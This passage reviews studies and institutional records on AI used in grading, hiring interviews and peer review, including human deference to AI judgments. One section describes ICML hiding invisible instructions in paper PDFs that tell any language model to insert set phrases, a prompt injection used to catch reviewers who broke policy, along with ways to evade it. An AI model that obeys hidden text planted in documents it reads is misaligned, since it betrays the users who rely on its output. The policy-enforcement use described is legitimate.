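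The day after the revised draft was due, students could take a quiz on the same economic concepts. Students in the two conditions did equally well. The AI condition's raw average was slightly higher (59% against 56%), but only because a larger share of its quizzes came from the first assignment, on which students scored much better. Lu and colleagues' analysis also held the quality of the final draft constant, which could hide learning from writing a better draft. By their estimates, including that learning would add only about half a percentage point. They suspect that a single revision gave students too little practice with each concept.

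Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, used a stricter test of learning. The trial randomly assigned 48 first-year science classes (1,176 students at four universities) to four kinds of feedback on three written scientific arguments. About two weeks after the third, students wrote a new argument under supervision, with no AI or internet access. Both columns in the table use a scale from 4 to 16.

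| Feedback | Improvement from draft to revision | Score on later unaided task |
|---|---|---|
| Two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-evaluation, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-evaluation, two classmates, then GPT-5 | 4.31 | 12.88 |

Students who went straight to GPT-5's comments improved their drafts more than students who got comments from classmates ($d = 0.25$), but scored slightly lower on the later task ($d = -0.12$), a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had to assess their own drafts against the rubric before seeing GPT-5's comments did better on both the drafts and the later task. On the later task, they scored 1.15 points higher than students who got only GPT-5's comments ($d = 0.39$).

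Ates attributes this advantage to students having to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. That fits the results, but no group assessed its own work without AI, so the advantage may come entirely from self-evaluation. Ates acknowledges that these students also did more work. Either way, teachers who already use AI feedback have reason to ask students to assess their own drafts first.

It is also easier for AI feedback to beat feedback from classmates than feedback from teachers. *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026) reports a trial in which 70 graduate students got comments on an essay from a teacher or from AI with one of two prompts. The better prompt produced comments that scored higher for quality than the teacher's, but the students' essays improved by similar amounts. This shows that highly rated comments don't necessarily lead to much better essays.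 But with about 23 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, so it doesn't show that AI and teachers are equally good.

In *Learning from examples*, by Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), people who practised with an AI writing tool did clearly better on an unaided writing test a day later than people who practised without it. In another version of the paper, *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who only saw an AI-written cover letter did as well as those who had practised with the tool. They seem to have learned by imitating a good example. Ates's system was instructed not to rewrite students' work, so it gave them criticism but no model answer. This may partly explain why the results differed, although a cover letter is also easier to imitate than a scientific argument, and Lira and Rogers's test came only a day after practice.

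J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* describes a much larger trial, from before schools had language models, that measured learning with a real exam. In 2019, researchers randomly assigned 178 state schools, with about 19,000 final-year students, to three groups. In one group, software gave instant comments and a score on practice essays for the national university entrance exam. A second group had the software and also got a grade and comments from a person about three days later. The third had neither.

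Both versions raised scores on the official exam essay by about 0.09 standard deviations. Students with human graders were more likely to find the comments very useful, although their scores didn't rise any more. The effect is small compared with the gains in revised drafts, but it's better evidence of learning because official examiners marked an essay that students had written without help. The software's comments may not have caused the gain, though, because students in both groups also wrote about one and a half more practice essays than the comparison group and discussed about 35% more of their essays individually with their teachers.

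### Job interviews with a voice agent

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested AI interviews with applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent said at the start that it was an AI and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters.

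A human recruiter made every hiring decision. Recruiters decided whether to make offers to the applicants they had interviewed themselves. When the agent had conducted the interview, a recruiter decided after reviewing the recording, the transcript and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test.

| Outcome, as a share of all applications | Human interviewer (13,557) | AI interviewer (40,103) |
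|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI interviews therefore led to about one extra offer per hundred applicants, a relative increase of 12%. The share of applicants who started work rose by 18%, and the share still in the job a month later rose by 17%. Among those who started work, 82% in both groups were still there after a month, so the gain in retention came from more offers and from a slightly larger share of offers leading to a job start (68% against 65%).

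In a survey, only 15% of the firm's recruiters predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% predicted fewer. Jabarian and Henkel attribute the increase in offers to the AI agent collecting better information. It covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics in half of its interviews, while human recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs.

Other explanations are possible. Judging by the transcripts, human recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, compared with 7% for the agent, so the agent may have interviewed some people more fully than a recruiter would have. Recruiters also knew who had conducted each interview, and gave the agent's applicants more medium scores and fewer low ones. They may have been more generous to people they hadn't met.

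After AI interviews, 56% of offers led to at least a month's employment, compared with 53% after human interviews. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Lower standards should have produced worse hires, so generosity alone is not a very good explanation.

Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI. This doesn't show that people want a machine to judge them, because all the applicants knew that a person would make the hiring decision. The voice agent also phoned those who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose, which may have swayed some toward it. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as another possible reason, since applicants could book AI interviews sooner. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely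 to pick the AI.

Applicants in the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm. Those interviewed by the agent found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3% against 6.0%). These answers come from a survey that only 14% of recipients completed.

About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures. A higher average offer rate doesn't help an applicant whose speech the software can't follow, as D.K. alleges happened at Intuit. The firm's savings are also uncertain, since recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person, according to eWeek.

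*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, warns that the trial covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian similarly cautions in an article from Chicago Booth, his business school, that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. This post doesn't undermine the random assignment, but a replication by researchers without ties to a recruitment company would be valuable.

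### Adviser, interviewer or judge

In none of these trials did a language model give a final mark, reject a paper or turn down an applicant.

| Trial | What the AI did | Who made the judgment that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues | Advised reviewers on their own reviews | Reviewers and conference organisers |
| Lu and colleagues | Suggested judgments and comments to teaching assistants | Teaching assistants |
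| Ates | Commented directly to students | Students decided what to change |
| J-PAL | Scored and commented on practice essays (software older than language models) | Official examiners |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Interviewed applicants | Recruiters |

Some of the benefits would probably be lost if the AI judged alone. The improvements in revised drafts seem the most likely to remain. Students in Ates's trial improved their work using AI comments that no teacher had checked, and the Brazilian software did as well without human graders as with them. But teachers still taught the students in both trials, and a comment can be useful on a practice essay without being accurate enough to decide a student's degree.

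In the Michigan trial, the assistants overturned 11% of the AI's judgments on rubric items, mistakes that would otherwise have gone straight to students. They averaged 4.7 corrections per first draft on the first assignment but only 0.7 on the second, which had clearer criteria. They caught more mistakes than people who defer to a machine would, because they knew the subject and, by their own account in interviews, formed their own view before looking at the AI's.

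ICLR's reviewers did not act on more than four in five of the suggestions they received. Some reviewers may not have bothered, but others will have had good reasons, and a system that edited reviews by itself would have made all of those changes. The trial also provides no evidence about reviews that a model writes from scratch, as in AAAI's pilot, because the system only commented on criticisms that a person had already made.

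The step from using AI as a helper to using it as a judge is largest in hiring. The voice agent asked questions well and kept to the guide, but that is no evidence that a model can weigh the answers. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to AI judging, in which applicants record their answers without an interviewer and AI assesses the recordings. PSG could test the step directly with the interviews it already collects, by randomly assigning each transcript to a recruiter or a model for scoring and then comparing how the people hired by each route perform in the job.

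## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to machine judgments

In the PSG and Michigan trials, a person made the final decision. This protects the people being judged only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. The people being judged may also respond to the machine, by acting differently in front of it or by rejecting its judgment as unfair.

### Following a biased shortlist

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose applicants for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so most were not professional recruiters. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified,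 and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who rejected the fifth therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that the researchers said came from an AI. Some recommendations were neutral, and others reproduced or reversed racial gaps measured in three real language models. The most extreme recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the researchers' statistical model estimates of how often participants picked more White applicants than applicants of other races.

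| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favoured White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants with no preference might as well have followed the AI's advice. The experiment shows that human reviewers can leave an AI's bias almost unchanged when applicants are similarly qualified, but not that people will pick a worse applicant on an AI's advice.

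Participants also had little chance of spotting the bias, because each saw only one extreme shortlist. A fair system that picked two of the four qualified applicants at random would choose two from the same group a third of the time. An employer has to look at many shortlists together to find this kind of bias, however careful its reviewers are.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing. This test, which some employers use in bias training, measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and status, by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. People who took it first made choices that were about 13% less stereotyped, but no comparison between individual conditions was statistically significant. The overall effect also concerned race and job status, not how closely people followed the AI, so it is weak evidence that such training reduces deference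 to the AI.

Participants who considered the AI's advice unimportant were only partly protected from its bias. They changed their choices by an average of 4% when the extreme recommendations matched racial stereotypes, but by 49% when the recommendations went against them. They may have resisted only the kind of bias they knew to look for, though this analysis was exploratory.

### Correcting a wrong mark

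*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a similar test with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this mark to a colleague or to an AI. The fair mark was 8 in one version of the exercise, which had four correct answers, and 2 in the other, which had only one.

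When the suggested mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no clear difference.

The label may matter less than the presence of a suggested mark. The suggested mark was always three points off. Teachers corrected only about half of that error when the mark was too low and a little over a third when it was too high, even though they had the correct answer in front of them. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may come from how these teachers normally mark, such as giving credit for effort. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, in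 the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned experiment with about 1,500 teachers. It includes a group without AI marks, which could separate the effect of the suggestion from teachers' usual marking.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of the AI's competence. The evidence for this is shaky because teachers rated the AI's ability only after giving their marks, and the paper reports both that they considered the AI less able than a colleague and that the AI label raised their opinion of the marker's ability. The extra deference to the AI was clearest among younger and more technologically confident teachers. These group differences are uncertain, but a school shouldn't assume that the teachers keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its marks.

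### When a human check improves the result

A human checker can also make things worse by overruling a machine that is right. Let $e$ be the machine's error rate, $c$ the share of its errors that the checker corrects, and $f$ the share of its correct judgments that the checker changes to wrong ones. The check improves accuracy only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report the figures needed to test this in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by commenting on effort instead of just saying "good job". Participants received advice from GPT-4, and the researchers chose cases so that its advice was right 80% of the time. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

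| Correct judgments | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Others alone | Others with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Cases the AI got wrong | 48.4% | 34.0% | 46.4% | 24.5% |
| Cases the AI got right | 74.9% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 86.6% |

The AI was wrong in 20% of its judgments. Tutors who used it corrected 34% of its errors but also replaced 20.6% of its correct answers with wrong ones. In every 100 judgments, they corrected about 7 errors and introduced 16 or 17, so the AI would have been more accurate without them. The tutors rejected more bad advice than the other participants did, but they also rejected more good advice.

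People did poorly on the cases the AI got wrong even when they had no advice, presumably because those cases were hard. When people and the AI tend to err on the same cases, a human checker catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than the checker's overall accuracy would suggest. Written explanations from the AI didn't help either. When tutors saw explanations, they were wrong on 75% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 66% when they saw only its verdict, and they took nearly twice as long.

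These were quick yes-or-no judgments with nothing at stake. A teacher who knows a student's work and has time to read it may do much better, as the Michigan assistants apparently did. But one of those assistants told Lu and colleagues that if the AI wrongly called something good, "I might skip over something."

The simplest way to keep people from relying too much on a machine's judgment is to have them judge the work before they see it. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a study of feedback in a university computing course, teaching assistants finished grading before the software showed them its draft comments, because the instructors worried about over-reliance. This order prevents the AI from influencing the grade, but it also means the AI can't help with grading.

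Warnings are another easy option. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who were told an AI could make mistakes absorbed less of its bias in a classification task. Of those warned, 93% later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. The experiment did not involve marking essays or choosing job applicants, so schools and employers would have to test whether warnings work for them.

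An applicant or student therefore learns very little just from being promised that a human makes the final decision. One of the researchers behind the Greek study told Monash University, in *AI blind spot* (2026), that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. An organisation could test its own oversight by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong score and recording whether the reviewer corrects it before anyone acts on it. It would also have to record how often reviewers overturn correct scores. These tests would not settle whether the human review satisfies the law.

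### Presenting oneself to a machine

Job applicants who expect an AI to assess them can present themselves differently, which changes the evidence it assesses. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them. Its 12 studies included 13,342 people, mostly recruited through Prolific.

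In one study, 1,789 people applied to join a pool of research participants by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, according to how well each described them. The researchers told some applicants that an algorithm would assess their ranking and others that a person would. Those who expected an algorithm tended to rank the analytical attributes higher. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 16 for applicants who expected an algorithm and 18 for those who expected a person.

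The effects were mostly small, but they appeared in several settings. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to resemble the American population, the difference was 0.30 standard deviations. Among 278 freelancers who applied for an event-planning job, those who expected an AI rather than a human recruiter rated themselves as more analytical, at 4.41 versus 4.02 on a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7). This result is less reliable because the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

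People also adjust their answers for human assessors, but less than they do for AI. On a seven-point measure of how analytically they approach tasks, participants averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when a human was and 5.85 when an AI was. If the first figure is close to the truth, the answers given to the AI were the least accurate.

This seems to happen because people believe that AI values analysis over intuition. When participants first wrote down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, they ranked themselves about as they would for a person. Adding a human decision-maker had a smaller effect. The median was 19 for people told that an AI would assess them first but a human would decide, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone.

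Goergen and colleagues estimate that 27% of participants would get a job only if an AI assessed them, assuming the employer accepts everyone above 6 on the seven-point scale. The average answer was close to 6, so a small change could move many people above that cut-off, and some would have passed it just by answering slightly differently on another day. The researchers found similar patterns with other cut-offs, but no cut-off came from a real employer.

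Most employers have a limited number of places, so if every applicant raised their score by the same amount, the same people would get the jobs. Selection changes when some people adjust more than others, and there is some evidence that they do, since the effect was stronger among younger people and undetectable above about 62. Selection could also change if an employer compares applicants who expected an AI with others who expected a person, which might happen when applicants can choose their interviewer.

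The belief may be wrong as well as unhelpful. Under AI assessment, participants also presented themselves as less creative and less concerned with ethical and social matters. An applicant for a social work job who does this could hide the qualities the employer wants. Telling applicants in advance what the system assesses would be a sensible remedy, although they could then exaggerate those qualities.

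### Fair procedures and welcome results

*The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Li and others (2023) in which an automatic grader made deliberate mistakes. Students were less likely to suspect an error when the grader had wrongly accepted their answer, and this harmed their learning. Students' satisfaction with a grader can therefore depend partly on how generously it marks.

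In their own experiment, Orgill and colleagues varied what students knew about the grading procedure. They randomly divided 155 American students in an introductory computing course into two groups, and a GPT-4 grader marked both groups' explanations of short programs. One group first read that the grader looked for overall meaning instead of keywords and was about as accurate as human graders. These students then answered quiz questions about this and saw accuracy figures beside each exercise.

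Researchers told one group of students that the automated grader was accurate. That group then rated its accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the other group, but they may only have been repeating what they had just been told. The information made them no more willing to let the grader mark a test. Students in both groups preferred immediate feedback from the machine to delayed feedback from a person, which suggests that they cared about speed as well as who was judging.

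Evidence about applicants is harder to interpret. In the PSG trial, fewer applicants reported gender discrimination after AI interviews, but the AI group also got more offers. Responses to author surveys, such as AAAI's survey on its AI reviews, can also reflect relief or disappointment about the result as well as opinions of the process. A better experiment would randomly tell people that either a person or an AI had decided their result. Researchers could then compare the two groups' reactions separately for good and bad results.

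Stated preferences are good evidence of what people will accept, and sometimes of what they value. Three-quarters of the Greek teachers' written reservations about AI marking concerned its inability to consider individual circumstances, such as illness or an abusive home. A more accurate grader wouldn't resolve that objection. But stated preferences are a poor guide to behaviour. The same teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, yet they corrected less of an overly harsh grading error when they thought an AI had made it.

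People's reactions to machine grades are a poor guide to the grades' accuracy. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers compared anonymous scores for ten pieces of student design work. The teaching assistants' scores were the most popular choice for six pieces and the AI's for the other four, although the teachers doubted AI's ability to recognise empathy in the work. Orgill and colleagues cite a study in which students who used an automatic grader wrote mathematical proofs that scored 11% higher, but only about half were satisfied with it and felt it had helped.

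Applicants who want a person to read their résumés won't necessarily get a better judgment, because a hurried human reader can also make basic mistakes. The best models that Castleman and colleagues tested usually picked the better-qualified candidate. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people included the clearly unqualified applicant in 15% of their shortlists. The two studies used different tasks, however, and the participants were not professional recruiters.

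Measurements sometimes support people's wish for a human check. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that the system's totals for handwritten university exams correlated with human totals at 0.97 but were 0.68 marks higher on average. That difference is enough to change the grade of a student near a boundary, and the study recommends against replacing human graders for those students. The second marker should grade these exams without seeing the machine's total, because the Greek teachers left so much of a wrong mark in place.

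## Records from schools and conferences that use AI judgments

The AI conference AAAI gave an AI review to every paper that reached full review for its 2026 meeting, 22,977 in all. Each paper also got at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labeled and gave no score or recommendation, and people made every decision. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who ran the pilot, report the results in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Authors and reviewers in the pilot had real papers at stake, unlike most people in the experiments on following AI advice.

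### One labelled review for every paper

The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable available model when the reviews took place in autumn 2025. Software first converted each paper's PDF to text, because GPT-5 misread some equations and tables when given only the PDF. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, covering its main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related published work. Finally, it drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

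A second model, o4-mini, checked for problems such as offensive or biased remarks, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. AAAI also made senior committee members responsible for spotting bias, according to its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). GPT-5 wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the computing credits.

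Biswas and colleagues tested whether the stages helped by having a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system caught 64% of them, while GPT-5 with a single prompt caught 43%. The full system caught 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. A model also judged whether each review had caught the error, so these may be the kinds of errors that models detect most easily.

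The organisers then invited authors and committee members to rate both human and AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
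| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The AI reviews therefore seemed better at finding errors but also more likely to make them. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study judged AI reviews of papers in Nature journals similarly. The most common complaint in written comments about AAAI's AI reviews was that they judged novelty and importance poorly.

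Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. But only 14% of the reviewers and senior committee members said an AI review had changed their view of a paper, while 56% said it had not. The reviews may have helped authors improve their papers more than they helped the conference choose among them.

The survey was voluntary, and its 2,009 responses about AI reviews covered at most 9% of those reviews. The averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions, with authors supplying 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. This difference makes the human reviews look worse if authors rate all reviews more harshly than committee members do, which is likely when the work under review is their own. It can't explain the whole result, because authors themselves preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee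 members did. Disappointment over rejection doesn't explain the higher thoroughness ratings either, since authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

The pilot does not show whether AAAI chose better papers, because every paper got an AI review and there was no comparison group without one. The ICLR 2025 trial of AI advice to reviewers did have a comparison group. The 2026 NeurIPS experiment also has one, and the senior reviewers who assess each review won't know whether its writer had AI help.

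AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, but reviewers now see the AI review only after submitting their own, so it can't sway their first judgment. AAAI is also giving senior committee members AI summaries of the reviewers' discussions. Even a summary that contains no judgment of the paper could affect a decision if it leaves out a reviewer's main objection.

### Reviews that don't mention the AI

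Authors at other conferences often have to guess whether a person wrote their reviews. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI during peer review. This figure is weak evidence of whether people or models are judging the papers, because it includes both reviewers who only used AI to correct grammar and reviewers who used it without reading the paper.

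Estimates based on the reviews themselves are lower. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that reviewers had help from a language model with at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. Pangram's figure of 21% for ICLR 2026 counts only fully AI-generated reviews, which is a narrower category, so the increase may have been larger than the difference between the two figures. But the figures come from different detection methods, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

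Detectors also make mistakes. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, some clearly AI-generated reviews seem to have escaped the detector. Pangram also has a commercial interest in attention to the problem. Plagiarism Today reports that Pangram analysed the reviews after Graham Neubig, who was suspicious of the ones he had received, asked for help on social media. Pangram could do this because ICLR publishes its reviews. At a conference that keeps them private, an author with the same suspicion would have only a few reviews to examine.

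Wu and colleagues examined 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS for changes in what reviewers write about. After language models became widely available, reviews grew longer and more fluent. Reviewers summarized more and gave less attention to originality and to whether others could replicate the work. These differences were clearer in reviews that appeared to have had AI help. Reviewers with little to say about a paper may be the most likely to use a model, so the models may not have caused all of these differences. Still, the reduced attention to originality fits the complaint from AAAI's authors and reviewers about poor judgment of novelty.

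Conferences and journals have different rules on whether reviewers may use AI. Fichtl and colleagues checked the rules of 111 of them in May 2026. Of the 48 leading medical journals, 28 banned reviewers from using AI and 18 allowed some uses. Of the 63 AI conferences, 13 banned it, 32 allowed some uses and 17 had no policy. Only AAAI and one medical imaging journal provided AI reviews themselves.

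Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review, and that conferences rarely disclose such automation. They also cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. In AAAI's survey, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future. These results are compatible, since a reviewer may find AI comments useful and still not want a conference to issue them.

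### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML, another large AI conference, tried to accommodate both sides in 2026 with two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models. Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their wording, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or write the review. Authors could require Policy A for their submissions, and the organisers assigned it only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

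Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how they checked whether reviewers kept to Policy A:

1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases.
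4. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was merely reporting it.

The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers from its reviewer pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 people, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without further review, even if their co-authors did not know about the violation.

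Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, so chance matches are not a serious worry. But they acknowledge that a match proves only that the reviewer used a model at some point, so the model may not have formed the opinion. They also say they are not judging the quality of the reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, compared with the 21% that Pangram flagged at ICLR. The difference doesn't show that ICML's rules nearly eliminated AI reviewing, because ICML took action only on Policy A reviews, while the total also includes Policy B reviews. The hidden instruction also worked mainly on reviewers who gave a model the PDF and pasted its answer into the form. Models usually followed the instruction in tests, but not always, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

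ICML used hidden text to enforce its two-policy rule against careless reviewers, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling the rule impossible to enforce. But the method will probably catch fewer people next time, because a reviewer can defeat it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the model's answer.

### Markly and No More Marking

Singapore's education ministry has built Markly, a tool that comments on students' essays. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use it, and some schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. Markly almost certainly runs on a language model, because it can write comments in a teacher's style after seeing three to five scripts the teacher has marked. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reports that teachers review, edit or reject its comments before students see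 them.

Tushara watched an English class at Canberra Secondary School in which students were on the sixth draft of a social media post, two weeks after finishing the first. Their teacher, Ghazali Abdul Wahab, said that marking six rounds by hand would have taken almost a whole term, instead of three weeks. Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali grades the work at the end without AI because he wants students to concentrate on the comments. The ministry says teachers are responsible for feedback, but that doesn't settle how other teachers will use Markly's grades.

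The time saved depends partly on how carefully teachers check the comments. In a class of 30, a teacher would have 180 sets of comments to read if each student wrote six drafts. The number of drafts shows only that students are revising more, and in the trials of AI feedback, more revision did not always mean more learning. The ministry is collecting feedback from schools and says it will assess the pilot before deciding how to use Markly more widely.

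No More Marking uses language models as judges in its assessments. Christodoulou and Wheadon report that, after a year of this, the spread of results has narrowed and children's results correlate more closely from one assessment to the next. Score compression could explain the narrower spread, but it wouldn't by itself raise the correlations, so a reduction in random error is more likely.

AI judged the writing in some schools and people judged it in others, and the correlations between sessions were similar in both groups. This is closer to a real comparison than anything in AAAI's pilot. It shows that the AI judges were about as consistent over time as the human judges, but not that the AI judges were right about individual children.

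Christodoulou writes that she has tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges and can't find a systematic one. Her company sells the assessments, and one person's attempts are a much weaker test than attempts by thousands of students with something to gain. The company still includes human judgments alongside the AI ones because, Christodoulou says, students should learn to write in ways that other people appreciate. That would still be a good reason if the AI became more accurate.

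### Texas: 64,489 requests for a second look

Some American states have machines score essays on a far larger scale, mostly with a different kind of software. Texas has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score written answers on its school tests, known as STAAR, while people check about a quarter of the scores. State officials say the engine is not generative AI like ChatGPT. The state developed it using thousands of Texas students' answers, which fits the older kind of scorer trained on local marks, so its record is weak evidence about how well a general language model would do. The officials' own reason is that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next, but the model behind a chatbot doesn't normally do that either.

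*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Human scorers handled all the requests, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026. Of those scores, 58% were originally given by the automated scoring engine and 42% by people.

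The engine accounted for more of the scores raised on review, but it also scores far more answers. If people gave the first score to about a quarter of the answers, their scores were more than twice as likely as the engine's to rise on review. This doesn't show that people are worse at scoring. They may get the harder answers, since the state says it uses human judgment "where it matters most", and schools choose which scores to challenge.

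A raised score doesn't always mean the original was a mistake. According to CoGrader, two trained Texas raters give the same answer different scores 25 to 37% of the time. If half of those differences are upward, a second rater would raise about 12 to 18% of scores even when the first scorer had done a normal job. Texas raised about 21% of the scores that schools challenged. Many of those increases could reflect ordinary disagreement between raters, although students still benefit from the higher score.

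The rise in requests is weak evidence that the engine got worse. Requests tripled while the number of raised scores only doubled, so a smaller share of challenges succeeded. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that more districts had learned they could ask. A student's chance of a correction therefore also depends partly on whether the local district knows and uses the procedure.

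*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests and that fewer than 0.5% of the written answers had their scores changed. Because nobody challenged the vast majority of scores, this figure doesn't measure the scoring engine's error rate. The state's routine human checks would give a better estimate if scorers read a random sample of answers without seeing the engine's scores.

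Texas says that without the scoring engine it would need four to five times as many human scorers, which would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, and that districts would get their results later. $20 million is a little over $6 for each student who took a reading test.

In September 2026, about 27,200 Texas students got extra credit through a correction separate from these requests. It followed the state's annual review of very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase. The engine had not scored any of those answers, as Menchaca reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (2026). The correction raised the results of about twice as many students as the challenges to longer answers did, so a state that checked only its AI scoring would have missed the larger problem.

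### A zero that should have been a six

Massachusetts had a clearer failure in 2025. In mid-July, a third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed that some essay scores on the state tests looked wrong. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two scores were off by one or two points, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6 (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*).

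The district reported the problem during the state's annual period for checking preliminary results. Cognia, the company that ran the scoring, investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others. It had resolved the problem by early August. The state blamed a temporary technical fault, which affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays.

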